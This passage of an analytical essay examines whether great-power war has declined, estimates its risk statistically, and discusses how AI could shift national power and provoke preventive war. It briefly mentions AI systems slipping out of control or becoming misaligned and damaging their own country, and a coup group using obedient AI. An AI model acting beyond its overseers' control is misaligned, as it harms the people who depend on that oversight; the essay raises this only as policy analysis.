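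If large wars kept arriving at the slower post-war pace, the slowdown would become statistically significant only after about another hundred years. Clauset gave Nautilus a range of 100 to 140 years, and said a model that accounted for who was fighting, where and why might shorten it. His simulations imply a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. He accepts that the risk may have fallen since 1945, but thinks a dramatic fall would have shown up in the data.

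Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found no downward trend over two centuries in how often wars occur or how deadly they are. The one exception was that the rate at which states started conflicts fell when the Cold War ended. He estimated that if humanity keeps fighting 50 wars a century, the chance of one that kills more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle is 13 per cent per century. That is lower than Clauset's figure mainly because Braumoeller's threshold is more than 70 million deaths, compared with Clauset's 16.6 million. He also found that international orders, such as the Western one, reduce war among their members but make war between rival orders more likely.

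#### What the critics' data leave out

Later studies looked for when the pattern changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same 95 wars but modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the largest, and found that the most likely turning point was 1950. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994. These results weaken the claim that nothing has changed, but finding several turning points gives us less reason to treat any one of them as the start of a lasting peace.

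A more serious problem is that the list of wars is incomplete. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that the Correlates of War list includes a nineteenth-century war only if Britain or France recognized the fighting parties as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it omits the Opium Wars. These gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which hides a later decline in war.

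Spagat and his co-authors turned to Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, which includes civil wars fought between regular armies. Up to 1950, an average of 1.34 of these wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is below 1 in 10,000. For wars with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the old rate predicts about 40, but there were 28. A number that low would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

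The evidence is weaker for very large wars, which matter most here. Project Mars lists three wars before 1900 in which more than 100,000 soldiers were killed, seven from 1900 to 1950, and four after 1950. Per year, these wars were about half as common after 1950 as in the half-century before, but about twice as common as in the nineteenth century. Spagat and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few cases, they could easily miss a real decline.

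Choosing 1950 as the break also helps Spagat and colleagues' case, because it puts the Korean War, which began that year, in the violent period. Cirillo, in a chapter of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), compared the long peace to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the holes. The comparison is a fair warning to anyone who picks a break after seeing the data, although Spagat and colleagues do offer historical reasons for theirs. They argue that both superpowers learned from Korea how damaging it was to try to change borders by force, and gained practice in keeping a war limited.

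Much of the argument also depends on whether to divide war deaths by population. Clauset objects that doing so assumes every extra person adds to the violence, as if doubling Canada's population would worsen a war in Yemen. That is a good objection when the question is how often wars happen. But the rate per head is the right measure of a person's chance of dying in a war, and it makes the case for a decline much stronger.

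The other question is whether to count deaths at all. Fazal (2014), in *Dead Wrong?*, argued that better medicine saves soldiers who would once have died, so war has become less fatal without necessarily becoming less frequent. Spagat and colleagues accept the effect but think saved lives are a real part of the decline. They are right about physical safety, but better medicine doesn't show that governments have become less willing to fight.

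Short runs of peace have already misled good scholars. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, a July 2020 review of Braumoeller's book, Reiter (2020) ended by noting that the world had gone without a war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine. He called this the longest such run since before Napoleon and wondered whether Pinker's vision had only been delayed. Azerbaijan and Armenia were at war two months later, and Russia launched a far larger invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

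The case that war has declined is strongest for wars between great powers. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a review of the debate, concludes that these wars have become rarer since 1945, though war in general may not have. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025), using a record that starts in 1495, finds that they were becoming less frequent in Western Europe well before 1945. If so, neither nuclear weapons nor American protection can fully explain the decline there.

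### A rough estimate for great-power war

The record of great-power war since 1945 is simple enough for a calculation by hand. In 81 years there has been none, unless one counts Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other. Suppose the chance of such a war was the same every year and call it p. The chance of 81 quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^81. To find the largest risk that fits the record reasonably well, set that chance to 5 per cent:

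(1 − p)^81 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036.

If the yearly risk of a world war had been above 3.6 per cent, a run this long without one would have had less than a one in twenty chance of happening. The 3.6 per cent figure is an upper bound, and the actual risk could be far lower.

Laplace's rule gives a single estimate instead. It starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for what happened. After n years without a war, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). With n = 81, that is 1/83, or 1.2 per cent. The chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), which for ten years is 10/92, or about 11 per cent.

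People who regard Korea as a great-power war often start counting from the armistice in 1953, which leaves 73 years without another. This barely changes the results, but it excludes the war that led them to choose a later start date. It makes more sense to keep all 81 years and count one war.

| How Korea is treated | 95% upper bound on yearly risk | Laplace, next year | Laplace, next ten years |
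|---|---|---|---|
| Not a great-power war, count from 1945 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Count from 1953 | 4.0% | 1.3% | 12% |
| One great-power war since 1945 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 21% |

Whether China was a great power in 1950 is a matter of judgement. It was very poor, but its army fought the Americans to a stalemate. Counting it as one makes the Korean War a war between great powers, which nearly doubles the ten-year estimate, from 11 per cent to 21. Replacing Laplace's starting assumption with a common alternative that gives more weight to very small risks cuts the 11 per cent to about 6. Reasonable people can therefore estimate the ten-year risk from the same 81 years at anywhere from 6 to 21 per cent, and even 6 per cent is too large for a careful planner to treat as zero.

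### Near misses and missing witnesses

The calculation counts every year without war the same way, whether that year was safe or merely lucky. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts the captain wanted to fire it but Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training program running on an American warning computer made it look as if a massive Soviet missile attack had begun. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

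*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by the London institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. If each had the same chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, the fact that none did would rule out, at the same 95 per cent level, only a chance above about 21 per cent per case. The cases weren't equally dangerous, though, and there were probably more than 13, because governments have reasons to hide such incidents.

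Near misses are also ambiguous, because they can mean that the world came close to disaster or that the safeguards worked as intended. The 1979 alarm fits the second reading quite well, since officers checked it against other sensors and found no sign of an attack. The submarine incident is more worrying because the outcome depended so much on who happened to be aboard.

The record is also biased because only survivors can look back at it. If any nuclear war would have killed everybody, every living historian would see an unbroken peace, however high the risk had been. The strength of this effect depends on how many people a war would leave alive. If there were many copies of the post-war world, each with a 3.6 per cent risk of nuclear war every year, about 5 per cent of them would reach 2026 without one. If a war left half the population alive, about 10 per cent of all the people living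 in 2026, across all the copies, would see a peaceful past. That share would be 100 per cent if a war left nobody alive.

Philosophers disagree about whether to reason over imaginary survivors in this way. The dispute hardly matters for a war on the scale of the last two world wars, which most people would survive and record, but it matters a great deal for human extinction. The fact that people are still here is weak evidence that they are safe from extinction, because no one would be left to observe it if it had happened.

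### What forecasters expect

Experts can use information that a count of years without a world war leaves out, such as the state of relations between Washington and Beijing. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, published a survey in February 2025 in which 40 per cent of 357 strategists and other specialists expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share who answered yes, not an estimate of the probability. If every respondent had put the chance at 40 per cent, none should have answered yes.

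In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among nuclear experts and 1 per cent among people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. These figures don't directly measure the risk of great-power war, because such a war could stay conventional and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could also kill that many people. Good forecasters tend to stay close to how often similar things have happened, which may help explain their lower estimate, since there has never been a nuclear war between two countries.

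Prediction markets add only limited evidence. A trader who is sure there will be no world war by 2035 has to tie up money for nine years to earn a few per cent, so the price of a bet on war can stay too high without anyone correcting it.

### If the risk does not stay constant

In the spring of 1914, no two of Europe's great powers had fought each other since France and Prussia made peace in 1871. Based on those 43 years, Laplace's rule gives a 2.2 per cent chance of war in the next year and about 19 per cent in the next ten. Those estimates would have looked sensible, but they took no account of the growth of German power, the tightening of alliances or the railway timetables that made mobilization hard to stop. The war that followed doesn't refute the estimates, because unlikely things happen.

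Even careful statistics about the past also cannot show how AI will change the risk of great-power war. Suppose the yearly risk was 1 per cent throughout the past 81 years. If it stays there, the chance of such a war in the next ten years is about 10 per cent. If AI raises the yearly risk to 3 per cent, the ten-year chance rises to 26 per cent, and if AI lowers it to 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 3 per cent. The past is the same in all three cases, so choosing between them requires evidence about how AI changes the causes of war, starting with which countries are strong.

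## How AI could change which countries are powerful

A country that builds the best AI model gains power from it only if firms and government offices put the model to work and that work adds to output or military strength. Building the model in the first place takes chips, electricity and researchers. A country can lead at one of these steps and fall behind at the next. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but still warns that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would have to find valuable jobs that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives.

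### Chips, electricity and researchers

America's largest lead is in chips. Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch can track the trade through customs records because nearly all of these chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. According to its October figures, reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the United States accounts for 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 and 78 per cent of that acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but about 10 per cent of the computing power, so its average chip is roughly half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres are Chinese, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, though outsiders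 may not know of every Chinese site.

The compute gap can also be expressed in years. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, by the estimate of Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Parrack's figure for the American lead in compute was about nine to one. If China's stock grew at the world's pace, it would reach today's American level in

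ln 9 / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.8 years.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that growth in chip sales has since slowed to about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, the same gap equals 2.4 years of growth.

The best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones, a much smaller lag than you would expect from the gap in compute. Copying is part of the reason. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time to answer, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. Comparisons of public models leave out whatever companies in each country keep internal, so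 outsiders don't know the true gap.

A country that copies another's AI methods still needs chips to run the resulting models. With a ninth of America's compute, China could train a model nearly as good as the American one but run only a ninth as many copies, unless its engineers found a way to run each copy with less compute. If AI agents do the work of employees, the country with less compute would have fewer of these workers.

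China has an advantage in electricity because it generates more than twice as much as the United States. An American company with enough chips may still wait years for a grid connection or a gas turbine. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have limited time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If allies host some of the data centres, the United States gains access to their power stations and building sites but depends more on governments it does not control.

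The United States has long relied on researchers from abroad. Among the top fifth of AI researchers in 2022, 47 per cent had earned their first degree in China, according to the think tank MacroPolo, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. Stricter American visa rules or better Chinese salaries could shift those shares within a few years. If AI does more of the research, researchers will matter less and chips will matter more.

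### What export controls have done

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Epoch attributes China's low share of computing power to its weaker chips and to these export rules. The two causes overlap, because the rules are a large part of why China uses weaker chips.

Smugglers get some chips into China despite the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz found that this pattern fits smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At $30,000 a chip, $3 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. Liang's figures imply a world stock equivalent to roughly 44 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, of which China has a tenth, or about 4.4 million. The Malaysian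 route would then account for only about 2 per cent of China's compute, though smugglers surely use other routes too.

The US has also loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a September collection of its experts' views, still listed chip restrictions among the big decisions ahead.

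The main argument against the controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, writes that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist, and that DeepSeek reportedly plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so some of this would have happened anyway. The controls have probably given the United States more time but also made China a stronger competitor later. Whether the United States benefits overall depends on how much a few years matter.

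On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers running a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website or app. It also exempts technology that is already public, and Chinese companies have released many of their best models for anyone to download. The rules would therefore have little immediate effect on American power. They would matter more if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, because developers in poorer countries would lose a free alternative to American products.

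### What a short lead is worth

Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and one is t years behind. If output grows continuously at a rate g, the leader's output divided by the follower's is

e^(gt),

where e is about 2.718. At today's growth rates a short lag hardly matters, but it matters a great deal if growth becomes very fast.

| Growth rate | Leader's extra output, follower six months behind | Leader's extra output, follower two years behind |
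|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 30% | 16% | 82% |
| 100% | 65% | 639% |

The six-month column roughly matches the current gap between models, and the two-year column roughly matches the gap in compute. Nobody knows whether economies can grow at 30 per cent a year, let alone 100 per cent, and most economists doubt that AGI would speed up growth that much.

These leads also shrink when growth slows. If growth returns to 3 per cent a year and the follower is still six months behind, the leader's extra output falls back to 1.5 per cent. A short lead in a fast period therefore gives a lasting advantage only if the leader uses it to do something the follower cannot later undo, such as disarming a rival or taking control of a scarce resource.

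A difference in growth rates is more serious, because its effects accumulate. If one country grows ten percentage points faster than another for ten years, the ratio of their outputs changes by a factor of e^(0.1 × 10), or about 2.7. China's output at market exchange rates is about two thirds of America's, so China would catch up in about four years if it grew ten points faster.

Smaller differences in growth also add up. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, modelled growth from 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster a year. Over twenty years, this would roughly double a country's output relative to one that did not embrace them. A country whose AI labs are six months ahead could easily end up behind if its government keeps agents out of hospitals and offices for a decade.

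### Why use may matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general technologies such as electricity change the ranking of great powers by spreading through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and put machine tools into many kinds of factory. If AI follows this pattern, how well the average firm uses it matters more than who built the best model.

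Ding has since described the AI race as a sprint to advanced AI followed by a marathon of adoption. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that AI accidents will slow some countries down. Suppose AI gives the leader ten points of growth a year but accidents take away four, while a rival that starts a year later gains eight and loses one. The leader nets six points a year and the rival seven, so the rival catches up seven years after the leader began. Jackson gives no such figures, and accidents may spread across borders and hurt both countries. But the example shows why a country can do safety work without losing its place in the race.

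In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Much of what makes a state strong, from planning a military campaign to running a ministry, is also open-ended.

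In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor described how slowly AI spreads where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals justifiably cautious.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Specialists had to fit earlier software to each workplace, but a capable agent could read the manuals and do much of the fitting itself. This is a good reason to expect AI to change offices faster than computers did. The argument is less persuasive for factories, where someone still has to buy and install machines, and for work that the law reserves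 for people.

Figures for AI adoption do not clearly favour either country. Microsoft estimated that 28 per cent of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, which ranked the country 24th in the world. The Chinese government's internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in China in June 2025, more than a third of the population, but it used a different method, so the two figures are not directly comparable. China leads in new industrial robots by about as much as the United States leads in compute. It installed about 295,000 in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

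JPMorganChase described these patterns in May 2026 as two bets. Americans are betting that the most capable models will give them a lasting advantage, and the Chinese that adoption, scale and physical machines will count for more. This contrast is too simple, as China may be pursuing both the most capable models and wide adoption, with fewer chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces general AI in Chinese state planning back to 2017 and argues that Beijing pursues it together with wide deployment. CNAS, however, found that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley.

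### From use to power

CNAS lists five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China.

- Economic growth and productive capacity: AI could raise output, which a government can tax and spend on weapons. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the countries with the best models need not gain most. Labour markets, public finances and social readiness also matter, and a country whose displaced workers stop spending could lose part of the gain.
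- Influence over information: a country whose AI systems answer the world's questions could shape what people elsewhere believe. Freely downloadable models spread widely, but their users can also alter them, which weakens the maker's control.
- New military capabilities: AI could improve weapons, intelligence and planning.
- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control: a country's own AI systems could damage it, and the damage could reach its rivals too.
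- Political effects: job losses could set voters against their government, or against the alliances and foreign commitments that it pays for.

The last two can weaken the leading country. A government that rushes AI into its army and power grid to stay ahead is more exposed to failures in those systems.

Analysts disagree most about military strength. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to multiply until the country leading in AI could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, thinks AI and drones are eroding the technological dominance that American forces have long relied on. The United States had major leads in stealth aircraft and precision weapons, but drones are cheap and AI spreads easily, so smaller states and armed groups can use both. He sees the war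 with Iran as America's first experience of this.

The two views depend on different kinds of AI. Software that guides a drone to a tank does not need the best model or a giant data centre, so it spreads to more countries. A system that designs new weapons and runs the factories that build them might need both, in which case the country with most of the world's compute would benefit most. Scharre's account fits the weapons of 2026 better. Aschenbrenner's requires advances in robotics that nobody has made, and even a brilliant design has to go through testing, contracts and production before it reaches a battlefield.

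### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The most ambitious claim about AI and national power is that the leader could end up with almost all of the world's output without firing a shot. Forethought's case for it begins with the observation that countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, however, a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output and so more AI and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. A simple equation for this is

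Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

in which Y₀ is starting output, k is a constant and the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.03. They start out growing at 6 and 3 per cent. After ten years their outputs are 5 and 1.4, and after fifteen years they are 20 and 1.8, so a lead of two to one has become eleven to one. Shortly afterwards the larger economy becomes infinite in the equation, which is a sign that the equation describes a limited period and not the whole future.

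Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. It thinks AI could raise the American share above that level, because Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives a share of about 70 per cent. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise compares AI with the "Great Divergence" between industrializing countries and the rest. But the same history also gives a reason to doubt that the United States would stay ahead, because other countries copied British machines, and the United States and Germany overtook Britain.

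No country makes everything it needs. America would have to replace Dutch chipmaking machines, and much else, before it could manage without trade. Forethought thinks a leading country might accept the loss of trade for a time, or threaten to stop trading to win better terms.

Forethought finds the objection about copying the hardest to answer, and for good reason. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. An AI system in Virginia might direct workers in a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed to offer that service, the German owners might keep most of the profit. The United States could therefore lose much of its advantage through the same competition that does much to keep its models ahead. To prevent this, the US government would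 have to stop American companies from making profitable sales to friendly countries.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected copying to decline because, once AI systems do the research, no human employees would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided the others did not attack or embargo it, though that is a large assumption. The argument also covers only secrets inside the laboratory, and foreigners could still take apart any robot the leader sold.

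Forethought tentatively concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies, which already produces more than half of world output, is the most likely to try, by extending today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, modelled when a head start grows and when it fades. In one version, wider use improves the technology at a rate β, and better technology widens use at a rate ρ. Meanwhile copying closes the technology gap at a rate a, and the follower catches up in use at a rate b. The lead grows if

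βρ > ab.

If a and b are both 0.2, their product is 0.04. The lead fades when β and ρ are both 0.1, and grows when both are 0.3. It can grow without an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in only about a fifth of them. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, which would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. These shares are weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. In 62.5 per cent of the draws, the assumptions made a technological lead self-reinforcing, and those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Sytsma presents the results as a guide to mechanisms, not as forecasts.

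Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times richer and then tries to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. A medium-strength effort prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of those with it. A rival that expected an intelligence explosion would therefore have a reason to act early.

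Another RAND paper, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight possible futures that depend mainly on how concentrated AGI development is. A summary republished by geopolitic.ro (2025) includes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralized development strengthens the United States and others trail, much as they did after the Soviet collapse. In "Cold War 2", development is spread among many actors and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development. The eight scenarios are not equally likely, and the present situation looks more like "Cold War 2" because several American companies are close together and Chinese ones are months behind. America's share of compute is the main reason to think "The New '90s" is still possible.

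CNAS's advice also assumes that a lead in AGI could be temporary. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. If the United States could catch up that way, China presumably could too.

### Power could move to companies

American companies, not the government, own the leading models and most of the data centres. Whether their success makes the United States more powerful depends on what the government can tax, buy or command.

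Forethought considers an extreme case in which one company outgrows the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning its factories, machines and buildings. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, which would give rivals and governments plenty of time to respond. Forethought later judged the scenario more plausible if AI first improves itself very rapidly. The scenario still seems unlikely, because a government would notice a company acquiring the industrial base of a great power.

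A company could gain a great deal of influence over a government by supplying its AI. If an army or a tax office ran on one supplier's models, the supplier could bargain over how the government used them, and officials would find it hard to shut the company down. AI companies already try to shape foreign policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI. The argument may be right, but Anthropic would also profit from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors.

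Governments can restrain AI companies by blocking exports, breaking up monopolies and, in an emergency, taking over production. A more worrying possibility is that a few people control both a leading AI company and the state. Forethought describes a small group that stages a coup and uses obedient AI systems to replace the officials and workers whose cooperation rulers normally need. Such a group could also block the foreign sales that spread technology, so it is one of the few actors that might try to outgrow the rest of the world economically. The United States could then dominate other countries more than ever, even though most Americans would have lost their say in how it used that power.

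## Why a fast shift in power can start a war

A government that expects AI to make a rival much stronger may act before that happens. It can try to catch up, steal the technology, negotiate, or start a preventive war, which is a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, political scientists worked out when such a war would make sense to the attacker.

### Why a deal should beat a war

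In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two states would fight when some peaceful division should leave both better off. War destroys lives and property, so they have less to divide after fighting than before.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. Fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the first state and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the second. Any deal that gives the first state between 0.6 and 0.8 of the territory is better than war for both. The width of that range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

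Fearon gave three reasons why sensible leaders might still fail to reach one.

- Each side has private information about its own strength and has reasons to bluff. If both states in the example believe they would win with probability 0.7, each demands at least 0.6, and no division can satisfy them.
- A deal can fail because nobody can hold one side to it once that side has grown stronger. This is the commitment problem.
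- The stakes may be hard to divide, as with a throne or a holy site. Fearon thought this was rarely the real obstacle, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere.

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that disputes over hard-to-divide stakes are also commitment problems. Two states could draw lots for a holy site, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser would not accept the result. Powell also showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when neither side has misjudged anything.

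### A worked example

In a simple example, two states divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.7, but a war later with probability only 0.2. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1, and whoever wins a war now keeps both prizes.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect

2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it now is the whole first prize, worth 1. Later, war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the declining state, so its rival has no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, less than it expects from war now, so it attacks.

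Both states would do better than in a war if the rising state could make a promise it could not break. If it promised to leave its rival 0.7 of each prize, the declining state would get 1.4 and the rising state 0.6. War gives the declining state 1.3. If war also costs the rising state 0.1, the rising state gets 0.5. The rising state would willingly make this promise today, but both states know that it would gain by breaking it later.

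If the prospect of nuclear retaliation raised the cost of war to 0.5, fighting would be worth 0.9 to the declining state. A later war would be worth less than nothing to it, so it might get nothing later, but it could still get the whole first prize. Peace would therefore be worth up to 1.0, and attacking would no longer be the better choice.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of fighting now | Most it can get from peace | Result |
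|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

War is no longer worthwhile for the declining state once the losses from fighting exceed 0.4. Raising those losses from 0.1 to 0.2 doesn't change its choice, because higher losses also weaken its threat to fight later, which lowers the value of peace by as much as the value of war.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose two states divide a prize every year without end, each year counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, and going to war means a one-off loss of a tenth of one year's prize. A state with a 0.7 chance of winning then attacks only if that chance will drop by more than about 3.4 percentage points in the next year. A fall from 0.7 to 0.2 spread evenly over five years therefore leads to war at once. Over twenty years, the same fall can pass peacefully, because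 the rising state can concede enough each year to make waiting worthwhile.

### What AI would change in the example

Advanced AI would affect several of the assumptions behind these results, most obviously the size and speed of the shift in power. If AI spreads mainly through hospitals, offices and factories over decades, power may shift slowly enough for governments to bargain over it. An intelligence explosion could shift it within months. Copying reduces the shift. If spies and published research let the declining state keep a 0.5 chance of winning in the two-period example, peace is worth up to 1.4 to that state and it has no reason to attack.

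The example also assumes that both states know the odds, which AI would probably make harder to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its computers. Both sides could then expect to win, which is Fearon's first reason for war and would add to the danger from the commitment problem.

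However, advanced AI might make promises easier to keep. Rendall and his co-authors note that it could help monitor arms control agreements and might let countries bind themselves in ways they can't now. AI could also raise or lower the harm a country would suffer in a war. That harm would fall sharply if the country could use AI to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

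The argument also depends on two less visible assumptions. The first is that the rising state makes the final offer, which leaves its rival with very little. If the declining state made that offer, and each side lost 0.1 by fighting, the declining state could demand 0.3 in the second period. Peace would then be worth up to 1.3 to it, the same as war. The second assumption is that a war now would settle the matter for good, which real attacks on weapons programmes have often failed to do.

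### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that could quickly make a country far harder to defeat, and several governments have used force to keep a rival from getting them. Iran damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, and Israel destroyed it in June 1981. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr during the Iran-Iraq War. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, and Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities.

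Governments have also considered such attacks and decided against them.

- Some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb. The Truman administration rejected preventive war, and in 1950 the Air Force suspended a general, Orvil Anderson, for advocating it in public.
- Kennedy's officials discussed attacking China's programme and sounded out Moscow about it in 1963. China tested its first bomb the next year.
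- In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites.
- The Clinton administration prepared plans in 1994 to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, and the two governments reached an agreement instead. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Nine countries built nuclear weapons after the United States, and no other state bombed their nuclear sites before they succeeded. Iraq, Iran and Syria had their nuclear sites bombed and have never built a nuclear weapon. The strikes may have worked, but attackers also chose countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons and whose programmes were easier to stop.

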